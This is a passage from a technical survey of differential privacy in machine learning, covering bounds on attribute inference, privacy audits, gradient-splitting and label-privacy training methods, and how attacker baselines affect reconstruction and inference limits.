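There is also a cruder bound that allows random batches, has no separate error term and does not need a budget. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let dₜ be the distance at step t between one person's clipped gradients under two values of the secret, whether or not that person is in the batch. Given the parameters so far, the divergence added by step t is at most a constant times (p dₜ / σC)². The total divergence is the average, over all possible runs with the real value, of the sum of these amounts. Since the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence,

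advantage ≤ k · p√(average of d₁² + … + d_T²) / (σC).

The constant k is about 0.77 for the Adult settings and 0.95 for the Purchase settings. When the advantage is small, the resulting limits are about 1.9 and 2.4 times those from the erf formula for the same distances. In the birthplace example, the limit would rise from 0.017 to 0.034. In the purchase example, it would rise from 0.01 to about 0.024 if the measured distances are typical of all runs and cover the most exposed shopper. Both limits would still be far below the membership bound.

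The trainer cannot observe the average over all possible runs but can estimate it by training several times. A few runs might miss a rare one in which the attribute affects the gradients much more, but this sampling error is limited because no distance can exceed 2C. The bound applies to the attacker's average success over all runs, so it does not rule out an individual run with an extreme first update.

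### Is it safe to publish the result?

Cherubin and colleagues warn that a hospital could reveal who is in its training data by telling patients its model's measured attribute leakage. Suppose the data includes one of two people, and either would have the most sensitive gradient in every batch. If their distances differ, the published figure shows which person was included. Cherubin and colleagues recommend keeping the figure private whenever membership is also a concern.

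They consider the final figure safe to publish if only the attribute is secret, because Rₜ takes every possible value into account and does not depend on the real one. That independence holds only for given parameters, because the real value affects the parameters, which affect later distances. But the bound assumes an attacker who sees all the parameters and knows every other record. She could calculate the distances for any batch herself, so she should learn little about the attribute from the final figure that she could not already find out.

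Publishing the whole sequence R₁, …, R_T would be much worse. For the unusual man above, the sequence would jump from 0.1C to 2C at each of the 30 steps when he was in the batch. An attacker who knew which steps these were could ignore the noise in all the others, and her advantage in guessing his age would rise from 0.11 to 0.88.

To report individual privacy values more safely, Yu and colleagues suggest telling each person only their own value, or publishing averages or quantiles with a little noise added. On MNIST, the average ε was 0.686, and the noisy average they could publish with a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1 was 0.681. A little noise is enough because no single record has much effect on an average. This approach would not work well for Cherubin and colleagues' figure, which depends on the most sensitive record in each batch.

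### Auditing with a record designed to leak

The methods so far try to set an upper bound on the leakage. An audit finds a lower bound by attacking the training procedure and calculating the least it must leak for the attack to have succeeded. Li and colleagues designed an audit for per-attribute differential privacy, which requires the usual (ε, δ) inequality to hold for any two inputs that differ in a single attribute. The audit covers one training step and uses the test described earlier, in which the auditor judges from a noisy gradient whether the challenger has changed an attribute of the record. The challenger changes it to another random value in about half the rounds, and the auditor reports a change whenever the noisy gradient is further than a threshold from the one she expects.

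After many rounds, she has a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR). The measured ε is the larger of

ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR),

at the threshold that makes it largest. Using records designed to leak as much as possible, Li and colleagues compared the measured values with a theoretical ε that treats the clipping norm C as the most an attribute can move the gradient. The Adult records have N = 14 attributes, and the theoretical value was between 1.14N and 1.86N times the measured one, or about 16 to 26 times. The last column below follows from the other figures, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

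| Clipping norm C | Standard deviation of noise | Theoretical ε | Theoretical / measured | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 73 | 1.14N | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 121 | 1.20N | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 75 | 1.33N | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 194 | 1.86N | 7.4 |

Li and colleagues see the gap as a reason to tolerate large privacy parameters when the threat is attribute inference. However, a successful attack gives only a lower limit on the leakage, and another record, another model or a better attack might reveal more. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) likewise found that audits of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 gave useful lower limits that fell short of the theoretical values, even though the auditors could insert their own gradients.

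The number of rounds also limits how large an ε an audit can measure. If Li and colleagues used 5,000 rounds here, as they did to compare random and designed records, about 2,500 of those rounds would have no change, and the smallest nonzero error rate they could observe would be 1 in 2,500. The measured ε could then hardly exceed ln 2,500 ≈ 7.8, however much the gradient leaked. Two of the four values in the table are already above 7.

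The auditor's test is also weak. Suppose the network has 10,000 parameters and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise alone puts the observed gradient about 10 away from the expected one, give or take 0.07. If changing the attribute moves the gradient by 1, the distance grows only to about 10.05, which is hard to notice. If the auditor instead measured the gradient only along the direction of that change, she would see a shift of ten standard deviations. She knows that direction exactly for a yes/no attribute, and for other attributes she could try each possible value.

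The theoretical values are not reliable either. They come from a textbook formula that holds only for ε below 1. With C = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives an ε of 97, whereas an exact calculation gives about 284. The general upper bound on the distance is also 2C rather than C, which would raise ε further. The ratio of 16 to 26 is therefore a poor guide to how much safer attributes are than whole records.

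For a single step, the auditor can calculate the best attacker's exact success rate from the distance between the record's two clipped gradients and the amount of noise, without playing the game. She would still have to search for the most revealing record, and failing to find a more revealing one does not prove that none exists.

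## Can training be designed to protect only the attribute?

Measuring an attribute's effect on the gradients gives a limit only after training, and only for the measured runs. The trainer could instead change the algorithm so that the attribute can never shift the sum of gradients by more than a small, chosen amount.

The formal goal is per-attribute differential privacy. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees*, define it without a δ. An algorithm M has the per-attribute parameter ε₀ if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one attribute of one record, and for every set E of outputs,

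Pr[M(X) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε₀ · Pr[M(X′) ∈ E].

An algorithm that limits the effect of replacing a whole record to ε also limits the effect of changing one attribute to ε, because changing one attribute is one way of replacing a record. Conversely, if the limit for changing one attribute is ε₀, the limit for replacing a record with d attributes is at most dε₀, because any record can be turned into any other by changing its attributes one at a time. If the tightest ε for a record with 14 attributes is 10, the tightest ε₀ is between 0.7 and 10. In the worst case, an attacker can guess a yes/no secret whose two answers are equally likely with 67% accuracy when ε₀ is 0.7 and with 99.995% accuracy when it is 10.

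For DP-SGD, the general theory gives only the upper end of this range, because clipping each record's whole gradient to norm C still allows the gradients of two versions of a record to be up to 2C apart.

Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues do better on simpler tasks. Suppose an agency publishes the share of people who have both attributes in each possible pair from a set of 14 yes/no attributes. There are 91 pairs, and each attribute appears in only 13. If every answer gets the same Gaussian noise, the privacy parameter for one attribute is √(91/13) ≈ 2.6 times smaller than for the whole record. They also show how to learn a robust linear classifier with a per-attribute privacy parameter that does not grow with the number of attributes. Every attribute can affect every entry of a neural network's gradient, so the gradient lacks the structure that helps with the pairs.

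### Splitting the gradient

Mahloujifar and colleagues get around this by calculating gradients with and without the protected values. In a simple version of their design, a bank picks a fixed reference value s* for the attribute, such as "not born abroad", and uses it for every customer. For each record it calculates the gradient with the reference value, and then the difference that the real value makes:

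hᵢ = ∇ℓ(θ, (φᵢ, s*))

rᵢ = ∇ℓ(θ, (φᵢ, sᵢ)) − hᵢ.

It clips only the remainder rᵢ, to a length of at most C′, and adds noise with standard deviation σC′ to the sum of all the hᵢ and all the clipped remainders.

Changing one customer's birthplace does not change hᵢ. The clipped remainders for the two birthplaces each have length at most C′, so the sum moves by at most 2C′. This bound holds for any network, data and parameters, so the bank does not have to measure anything. If the attribute has only two values and one is the reference, the remainder for the reference value is zero and the sum moves by at most C′.

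The ratio of 2C′ to the noise is the same as that of 2C to the noise in ordinary DP-SGD, so the same σ gives the same limit on the attacker's advantage. With the split, the bank can either add less noise for the same limit or get a lower limit with the same noise.

The customer from the earlier one-step example illustrates both options. His gradient with the reference value has length 1.5, and being born abroad would add a remainder of length 0.47, which C′ = 0.5 leaves unclipped. The figures below are calculated for one step on the full dataset. The guaranteed limit holds for any model with a yes/no attribute.

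| Method | Noise | Guaranteed limit for birthplace | Actual advantage for birthplace | Actual advantage for presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, C = 1.5, σ = 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Split, C′ = 0.5, σ = 3 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Split, C′ = 0.5, σ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

With the same noise as before, the split lowers the guaranteed limit from 0.68 to 0.13, but the customer's real exposure does not change. With a third of the noise, the guarantee is still better than DP-SGD's, but his birthplace leaks almost three times as much. Ordinary DP-SGD was protecting this attribute more than its guarantee showed, and cutting the noise removes that extra protection.

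The choice of C′ also affects what the model can learn. When a remainder is longer than C′, clipping weakens the attribute's influence on training. At C′ = 0, the bank would be training on a dataset in which nobody was born abroad, so the attribute would be perfectly protected, but the model could learn nothing from it.

Splitting the gradient this way gains nothing when the attribute is a label with two classes. The gradients for the customer's two possible incomes are 3 apart, so the remainder has length 3, twice the length of his whole gradient.

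### Membership and random sampling

The split removes the general limit on membership inference. The bank does not clip hᵢ, so a record with unusual known features can move the sum by any amount. Even if the bank also clipped hᵢ to length C, the noise would still be proportional to the smaller C′. In the last row of the table, with C = 1.5, a record could then move the sum by up to 2, four times the noise. Mahloujifar and colleagues say their guarantee does not necessarily limit membership inference.

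Random sampling creates a less obvious problem. Much of DP-SGD's protection comes from hiding which steps used a person's record. If the bank used the same batch for both parts of the gradient, the lightly protected hᵢ could reveal whose records were in that batch.

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that sampling does not help in general when some features are public. In their example, an algorithm publishes each sampled person's known features with a randomised version of one secret bit. Anyone can see who is in the sample, and a sampled person's randomised bit reveals as much as it would if the algorithm had used everyone.

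Their remedy is to draw two separate batches at each step:

1. Draw a batch of records, calculate their gradients without the protected values, and average them.
2. Independently include each record in a second batch with probability p.
3. For each record in the second batch, calculate the gradient with and without the protected values, subtract, and clip the remainder.
4. Average these remainders, add noise, and combine the result with the average from the first batch to update the model.

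A record's appearance in the first batch now reveals nothing about whether its protected values were used. With batches of equal size, the method calculates about three gradients for every one that DP-SGD calculates. Measuring the effect of every possible age in the Adult data would take far more, at 74 gradients per record.

### Feature differential privacy

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that this algorithm satisfies feature differential privacy. The definition uses a function Ψ that returns everything public about a record, such as some of the columns in a table or a blurred copy of a photograph. Two datasets count as neighbours only if they differ in one record and the two versions of that record, x and x′, have Ψ(x) = Ψ(x′). Label differential privacy is the special case in which everything except the label is public.

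This is a replace-one definition. An add-remove version is harder to define because the public features already show that the person is in the data. Mahloujifar and colleagues define one using a simulator, an idea from cryptography. The simulator is given all the other records but only the public features of this one, and it must produce models with nearly the same distribution as real training does. If it can, the protected values have had little effect on the model.

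Any algorithm with an ordinary add-remove guarantee of ε also satisfies the add-remove form of feature differential privacy with the same ε. At equal ε, the two methods therefore have the same guaranteed protection for the attribute, and their accuracy can be compared directly.

Mahloujifar and colleagues did this on the Purchase100 shopping data, treating 100 of the 600 products and the label as public. To compute the gradient without the protected values, they replaced the other 500 products with random noise. The split method was 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than DP-SGD, reaching 24.2% at ε = 4 and 46.8% at ε = 8. Training on the public features first and then running DP-SGD on everything reached only 9.2% and 24.6%, little better than DP-SGD alone.

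The split was less important on advertising data from the company Criteo. The best method there was public training followed by a few steps of DP-SGD, which did only slightly better than DP-SGD alone. Mahloujifar and colleagues think the public features in this data carried little information unless the model learned from them together with the private ones.

They also trained image generators, with blurred copies of the training images as the public features. They scored the results by FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. For animal faces at ε = 8, DP-SGD scored 286.7 and produced nothing that looked like an animal. Training on the blurred images first and then running DP-SGD scored 115.5, and replacing DP-SGD with the split method in that second stage scored 101.9. Some of that improvement may come from an extra step that threw out blurry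 results. For bedrooms at ε = 0.5, the two versions of the second stage scored almost the same, at 42.4 and 43.2. Most of the benefit for images came from training on the public features first, not from splitting the gradient.

### Protecting only the label

Labels allow a simpler approach, which is to randomise them before training starts. In randomised response, a technique from the 1960s for surveys on embarrassing subjects, each of K possible labels stays the same with probability

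e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise changes to one of the others at random. Unlike DP-SGD, training can then use the noisy labels for any number of steps without leaking more, because all of those steps are post-processing.

Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, improved on randomised response by using a prior for each record's label. Their algorithm keeps only the k most likely labels and applies randomised response among them. If the true label is not among the k, it picks one of them at random. It chooses k to maximise the probability that the output is the true label.

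Suppose four labels have prior probabilities of 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%, and ε = 1. Ordinary randomised response returns the true label 48% of the time. With a shortlist of the two most likely labels, the true label is on the list 90% of the time and is then returned with probability 73%, so the output is right 66% of the time. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues proved that no other method with the same ε returns the true label more often.

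The priors can come from the training itself. The trainer randomises the labels in one part of the data, trains a model on them, and uses the model's predictions as priors for the next part. The trainer randomises each label only once, so the total privacy loss remains ε. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The second column is calculated from the formula and applies to training in one stage.

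| ε | Noisy labels that are correct | Test accuracy, one stage | Test accuracy, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 45% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 69% | 89.9% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 94.5% |

The same network reached 95% accuracy without privacy. At ε = 2, more than half of the labels in the one-stage version were wrong, but the model still classified 82% of new images correctly because random errors largely cancel out over many similar images. At ε = 8, nearly all the labels were unchanged, so high accuracy is expected.

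The best DP-SGD result that Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues list for ε = 3 is 69.3%. The comparison with their method is imperfect because they used a larger and better network than the earlier studies could, and because DP-SGD also protects the images, which their method does not. However, the published ε values for DP-SGD use the add-remove convention, so DP-SGD would need more noise to match their label protection exactly, which would widen the gap.

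More classes make the task harder. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy at ε = 3 was 29%, compared with 76% without privacy. For numeric labels, such as the amount of a medical bill, *RPWithPrior* (2026) replaces the shortlist with an interval, chosen from the prior, that contains all the randomised answers.

### When some features are sensitive too

Advertising often falls between the two cases. A company may know which website showed an advertisement and when, while the viewer's earlier interest in the product and whether they bought it are private. Chua, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features*, protect the label and some of the features and treat the rest as known to the attacker. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in the protected values of one record.

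Their algorithm, called Hybrid, does not split gradients. It divides the privacy budget ε between two phases:

- In the first phase, it sets the sensitive features to zero, randomises the labels, and trains in the ordinary way with a correction for the label noise. This uses 60% of the budget, up to a maximum of 3.
- In the second phase, it runs DP-SGD on the full records with the rest of the budget.

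Chua and colleagues tested it on about 40 million advertisements from Criteo, predicting whether a user would click. They arbitrarily treated every even-numbered feature as sensitive. The table shows how much each method increased the ranking error (one minus the AUROC) relative to training without privacy.

| ε | DP-SGD, up to 3 epochs | Hybrid, up to 3 epochs | DP-SGD, 64 epochs | Hybrid, 64 epochs |
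|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1% | 15.4% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 4.3% |

With short training, Hybrid was much better than DP-SGD at every ε. Most of this lead disappeared when the DP-SGD training ran for 64 epochs, and DP-SGD was better at ε = 1. At that setting, Hybrid's first phase flips about 35% of the labels, which may outweigh the benefit of the known features. At ε = 3, the AUROC after long training was 0.793 for Hybrid and 0.791 for DP-SGD, compared with 0.806 without privacy.

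Hybrid kept a clearer lead on two other advertising datasets, but Chua and colleagues ran DP-SGD for at most about three epochs on those. A company that can train for a long time might get much of Hybrid's benefit without deciding which features are public.

### What if the known features give the attribute away?

A model can satisfy any of these guarantees and still help an attacker guess the protected value. This is clearest with label differential privacy, where an attacker who knows a person's features can enter them into the trained model and get a predicted label. If the model is 92% accurate, that prediction will usually be right, however well the training hid the person's label.

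The usual reply is that the guarantee limits what one person's protected value adds to the model, so the attacker would have done almost as well if the trainer had replaced that value with another. Mahloujifar and colleagues make this explicit in their bound on attribute inference, which starts from the best guess based on the public features alone.

This reply works if the attacker already knows the other features. If she does not, the design may help her learn them. Suppose a bank protects the gender column in the Adult data and treats everything else as public, so the column that marks people as husbands or wives gets little or no protection in training. An attacker who recovers that entry from the model also learns the person's gender. Ordinary DP-SGD would have protected both columns.

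Protecting every attribute separately is safer but does not fully solve the problem. If two columns record the same fact, changing that fact changes both columns, and the guarantee weakens from ε₀ to 2ε₀. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues point out that, in general, the guarantee for any k attributes together is comparable to ordinary differential privacy with kε₀.

Another option is inferential privacy, a definition that allows for dependence between the values in a dataset. It could in principle cover a sensitive feature along with the features that predict it. Mahloujifar and colleagues discuss this definition but know of no training algorithm that satisfies it and also benefits from the public features.

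Deciding what is public is therefore the hardest part in practice. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a car photograph with the number plate blurred, which still identifies the owner if the car is the Batmobile. Software that finds and blurs plates will also miss some. Mahloujifar and colleagues advise against copying the public features they chose for their own experiments.

### Are these methods practical?

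Cherubin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that attribute-private mechanisms are "impractical for ML" and measured the leakage instead. But the work they cite for this claim is about a different problem. According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, that work aims to hide facts about a whole dataset or the population behind it, such as the proportion of women, rather than the values in one person's record.

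The remark was already too pessimistic about labels for individual records, given the CIFAR-10 results from 2021. Methods for input attributes also existed, such as the one in *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (2020), which trains models under a guarantee that covers only each person's sensitive attribute and treats the other features and the label as public. The later experiments on shopping data and images show large gains over DP-SGD at the same ε, but a shopping model that is right 47% of the time at ε = 8 is still much less accurate than one trained the ordinary way.

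Neither Mahloujifar and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues tested the case that Cherubin and colleagues studied, in which one column is secret and all the others are known. The measured distances give some idea of what the split could achieve there. For age in the Adult data, the largest distance between two clipped gradients was typically about 58% of 2C. Clipping never moves two gradients further apart, so the unclipped gradients were at least that far apart. Whatever reference age the bank chose, at least one age would have a remainder of length 0.58C or more. To leave such remainders unclipped, C′ would have to be at least 0.58C. The bank would therefore lose its general limit on membership inference and reduce the noise by a factor of at most 1.7.

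By the same calculation, the noise can be up to about 13 times smaller for the single purchase. The split helps most with attributes like this one, which have little effect on the gradients.

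## How much do the attacker's prior odds change the bound?

An attacker who must choose among 74 equally likely ages has a harder task than one who has narrowed the choice to two. Bayes security does not reflect this difference because it is always calculated for the worst prior, a fair choice between two values. A bound that uses the attacker's real prior odds can be much lower, even if nothing is known about the gradients.

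In principle, the best possible success rate has an exact formula. For each output of the training, the attacker works out how probable each value of the attribute is and names the most probable one. Her success rate is the average of that highest probability. Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues (2021) proved in *Formalizing Attribute and Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* that no attack can beat this one. They could calculate its success for membership inference on a small linear regression, but not for a neural network, which has too many parameters. Kulynych and colleagues avoid this calculation with a bound that needs only the attacker's baseline and a curve that describes the noise.

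### From a membership test to a success rate

The curve is the trade-off function f, which gives the lowest false negative rate that any membership test can reach at each false positive rate α. In the Adult example, f(0.05) is about 0.93, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of non-members must miss at least about 93% of members. With perfect privacy, f(α) = 1 − α, and no test does better than random flagging.

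Let b be the baseline, the success rate of the best guess without the model. The theorem is

success ≤ 1 − f(b).

The proof compares the real model with a reference model trained without the target's record:

1. Take any set of outputs, and treat it as a membership test that says "used" when the output falls in the set. If the reference model lands in the set with probability α, then α is the test's false positive rate. The real model therefore lands there with probability at most 1 − f(α).
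2. For each value s of the attribute, apply this to the set of outputs that make the attacker name s. If she names s with probability κₛ after seeing the reference model, she names it with probability at most 1 − f(κₛ) when s is the real value.
3. Average over the values, weighted by the prior. The function 1 − f is concave, meaning that it curves downwards, so the average of 1 − f(κₛ) is at most 1 − f(the average of κₛ).
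4. The average of κₛ is the attacker's success rate with the reference model. That model contains nothing about the secret, so the average is at most b. Since 1 − f never decreases, the bound follows.

These steps don't require the secret to be an attribute, so the expression that limits attribute inference also limits reconstruction and re-identification. In reconstruction, the attacker succeeds if her guess is close enough to the whole record, and b is the success rate of the best fixed guess. In re-identification, she succeeds if her description fits the unknown record and no other record in the dataset, and b is her best chance of doing this without the output.

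For one step on the full dataset, the add-remove test has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are 1/σ standard deviations apart. The bound becomes

1 − f(b) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + 1/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. In other words, convert the baseline into a number of standard deviations, add 1/σ, and convert back. With σ = 1 and b = ½, the result is Φ(1), or 84%.

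This is exactly the success rate of the attacker who guesses the bank customer's income from two opposite gradients, so no bound that uses only f and b can be lower at this baseline. Kulynych and colleagues conjectured that their theorem is exact in some non-trivial cases, and the income example is one of them.

Using the replace-one curve in the same theorem would give a limit of 98%. The add-remove curve gives a tighter limit here because the reference model is halfway between the two possible models, at a distance of C from each, while the two are 2C apart.

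### A yes/no attribute with unequal odds

The general theorem is too pessimistic for most yes/no attributes, because their two values are not equally likely. With unequal odds, steps 3 and 4 of the proof cannot both be tight. Step 3 is tight only if the attacker would guess both values equally often after seeing the reference model, while step 4 is tight only if she would always guess the more common one.

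Kulynych and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound for two candidates. Let π be the probability of one of them, and let f now be the replace-one curve. A test with false positive rate α makes the attacker wrong with probability (1 − π)α when the secret is the other candidate, and at least πf(α) when it is this one. Her total error is at least the smallest value of

(1 − π)α + πf(α)

over all α. The table applies both bounds to one step with σ = 1. The last column is also what the best attacker achieves against opposite gradients.

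| Baseline (share with the common value) | General bound | Bound for two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 70% | 93.6% | 86.1% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.05% |

At a baseline of 90%, the special bound lowers the limit on the attacker's gain from 8.9 percentage points to 3.0. In tests with three noise levels, Kulynych and colleagues found that it was tighter than the general theorem and earlier bounds at every baseline.

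Prior odds help even more when there is also a limit on how far the attribute moves the gradient. The customer's birthplace moved it by only 0.32C. If 10% of customers were born abroad, the observed gradient would have to be about seven standard deviations from its expected value before "born abroad" became the better guess. The attacker would practically never change her mind, so her gain would be close to zero. She would still learn a little, since a gradient one standard deviation further than usual towards "born abroad" would raise her estimate from 10% to about 13%.

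### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau added noise to the results of its 2020 census under differential privacy. For the state-level data, ε was 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Kulynych and colleagues calculated the largest gain that an attacker could make over any baseline:

| Analysis | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| From the single pair (ε, δ) | over 99 percentage points |
| From Rényi differential privacy | 73 points |
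| From the trade-off function | 52 points |

The release is the same in each row. A guarantee of ε = 10.6 alone would allow an algorithm to shift the odds by a factor of 40,000 with every output. With the census noise, only extremely rare outputs shift the odds that much, and the trade-off function shows how much the other outputs reveal.

If an attacker wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues calculate that the attacker can gain less than 0.001 percentage points. This figure presumably comes from the bound for two candidates. For a bell-shaped curve with the same worst case of 52 percentage points, the general theorem gives a bound of almost 0.01 percentage points.

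The attacker could learn much more than her small gain in accuracy suggests, because that gain could not exceed 0.01 points even if the Bureau published every diagnosis. If the same bell-shaped curve describes how well she can tell the two versions of a record apart, she could flag up to 18% of the people who are ill while flagging 1% of healthy people. About 1 in 550 of the people she flagged would have the disease, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the population.

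### Less noise for the same limit

A tighter calculation also lets a company add less noise. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They wanted no attacker to gain more than 15 percentage points over any baseline. Their analysis met that limit with about 20% less noise than one based on Rényi differential privacy, and the model's accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

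The task has two answers, so 52% is barely better than random guessing. The old analysis required slightly more noise than this model could tolerate, which made the improvement unusually large. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a limit of 25 points, accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%. In a simulated service that adds noise to its answers to statistical questions, the new analysis allowed 15 questions instead of 5 while keeping the gain to at most 20 points over a baseline of 10%.

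These improvements come from better accounting and require no assumption about the attacker's prior, since the target for the language model covers every baseline. The bound has also been used outside DP-SGD. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it to compare differential privacy with another kind of guarantee at the same baseline, and shows that the bound still holds when the attacker sees only the output and none of the other records.

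### Why whole records are easier to protect

An attacker recovering a whole record has far more candidates to choose from than one guessing a yes/no attribute, so the baseline is much lower. The next table applies the general bound to one step with σ = 1, assuming all candidates are equally likely.

| Candidates | Baseline | Highest success | Gain in points | Success / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
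| 2 | 50% | 84% | 34 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 29 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 0.32 | 33 |

The same noise that lets an attacker guess a yes/no secret correctly 84% of the time stops her from picking the right one out of 10,000 candidates more than once in 300 tries. The model improves her chances by a larger factor as the list gets longer, but her prior odds are then so low that she still rarely succeeds.

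The attacker's prior odds also matter for an attribute with many values. In the Adult example, an attacker who must choose among 74 equally likely ages has a baseline success rate of 1.4%, and the approximate curve limits her to about 1.9%. If she has narrowed the age to two possibilities, the limit is 55.5%, as before.

The benefit shrinks if a near miss counts as success. With ten equally likely age bands, the best fixed guess is within one band of the truth 30% of the time. The bound is then 68%, which is 38 points above that guess's success rate, compared with a gain of 29 points when the answer must be exact. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) tested approximate attacks on columns for age and postcode in two public datasets. The attacks consistently beat the prior and sometimes matched the paper's bounds.

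*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) had already derived the same kind of bound for reconstruction and built an attack to check it. The attacker sees every noisy update, knows all the other records, and has a list of candidates for the missing one. At each step, she subtracts the known gradients from the update and takes the dot product of the remainder with each candidate's clipped gradient. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way, so she adds up each candidate's dot products over all steps and picks the candidate with the highest total.

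When Hayes and colleagues trained the last layer of an image classifier on 500 photographs, this attack came close to the bound with ten candidates. But it needed the detailed knowledge. In another test, an attacker who did not subtract the other records' gradients did no better than chance once there were 128 other records.

Hayes and colleagues also showed that ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction. They trained for 100 steps at different sampling rates, adjusting the noise to keep ε at 4. With ten candidates, the bound on the attack's success rate was about 20% at a sampling rate of 0.01 and 35% at 0.99. Their attack succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, respectively.

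Their candidates were unrelated images, whose gradients tend to point in different directions. Versions of one record may have almost the same gradient, so the bound can be much looser for attributes.

### Bounds that count information

Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, use the prior in another way, through a result from information theory called Fano's inequality. A secret with 100 equally likely values contains log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of information. If the model reveals at most 1 bit, the attacker must still be missing 5.64 bits. Someone who is wrong with probability t is missing at most

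h(t) + t log₂ 99

bits. The term h(t) is her uncertainty about whether she is right, and the other is her uncertainty about which of the 99 remaining values is correct when she is wrong. For this to reach 5.64, t must be at least 0.72, so she is right at most 28% of the time.

Fano's inequality uses only the total amount of information and has to allow for the most helpful way of spreading it over the possible outputs. The trade-off function also captures how Gaussian noise spreads it, and gives lower limits. Hayes and colleagues compared the two for one step with σ = 1, using the advantage (the gain divided by the largest possible gain):

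| Candidates | Fano, by formula | Fano, by simulation | Hayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.322 |
| 100 | 0.346 | 0.210 | 0.077 |

The last column comes from random sampling. The exact formula gives 0.321 for ten candidates and 0.083 for 100, so the published estimate of 0.077 for 100 candidates is slightly too low to serve as an upper bound. Kulynych and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the trade-off function numerically instead of sampling.

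Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024), in *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, give formulas for algorithms with δ = 0. If m candidates are equally likely, the attacker's success is at most the smaller of

e^ε / m and 1/m + ((m − 1)/m) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

For ε = 1, the limit is 73% with two candidates, 27% with ten and 2.7% with 100. These limits are close to the best possible, since randomised response with the same ε returns the true value 73%, 23% and 2.7% of the time. With two candidates, the limit matches that of the replace-one membership test, so here too a binary attribute gets no extra protection in the worst case. The formulas do not apply directly to DP-SGD, because its Gaussian noise never achieves δ = 0 at a finite ε.

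For a secret such as a medical bill, the size of the attacker's error matters, not only whether her guess is exactly right. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, give a lower bound on the attacker's typical error, as a fraction of the error she would make by guessing the population average. They developed the method mainly for images, but it also covers a single attribute. If the secret follows a bell curve and training reveals at most γ bits about it, the fraction is at least 2^(−γ). One step with σ = 1 reveals at most 0.72 bits, so the attacker's typical error is at least 61% of what it would be without the model. For the whole Adult training run, a similar calculation gives at least 98%.

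### Who chooses the baseline?

A bound that depends on the attacker's baseline gives whoever publishes a model a reason to assume a baseline that requires less noise. Suppose a company promises that one training step will raise an attacker's success rate by at most 1 percentage point. If it assumes the attacker must choose among 10,000 equally likely values, a noise multiplier of 0.72 is enough. But if she has already narrowed the list to two values with opposite gradients, then with that noise she will be right 92% of the time, 42 points better than guessing.

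Kulynych and colleagues raise this objection themselves and warn that a baseline set too low could turn their method into "privacy theater". They answer that anyone who uses a baseline should have to justify it openly and show that it represents realistic threats. For a hospital's records of HIV status, they suggest considering at least two attackers. A marketer with no specific target would guess from how common HIV is in the population. A journalist investigating one patient could look up that person's background and make a better guess. Kulynych and colleagues leave detailed rules for choosing baselines to future work.

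The choice of baseline can be especially extreme for images. Hayes and colleagues considered an attacker with no background knowledge who has to get every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph approximately right. If all colour values are equally likely, her baseline is about 10⁻¹⁸⁵⁰. With δ = 0, the simple limit be^ε would then rule out certain success until ε exceeded 4,000. But colour values in real photographs are not all equally likely, and anyone who has seen a few photographs can make a better guess. Hayes and colleagues also found that reconstructions were easy to recognise when only 60% of the values were approximately right.

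Reporting only the success rate can make a model seem to leak more than it does when the baseline is high. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that an attack may succeed often because the test gave the attacker a short list of candidates or a lot of side information, not because the model leaked.

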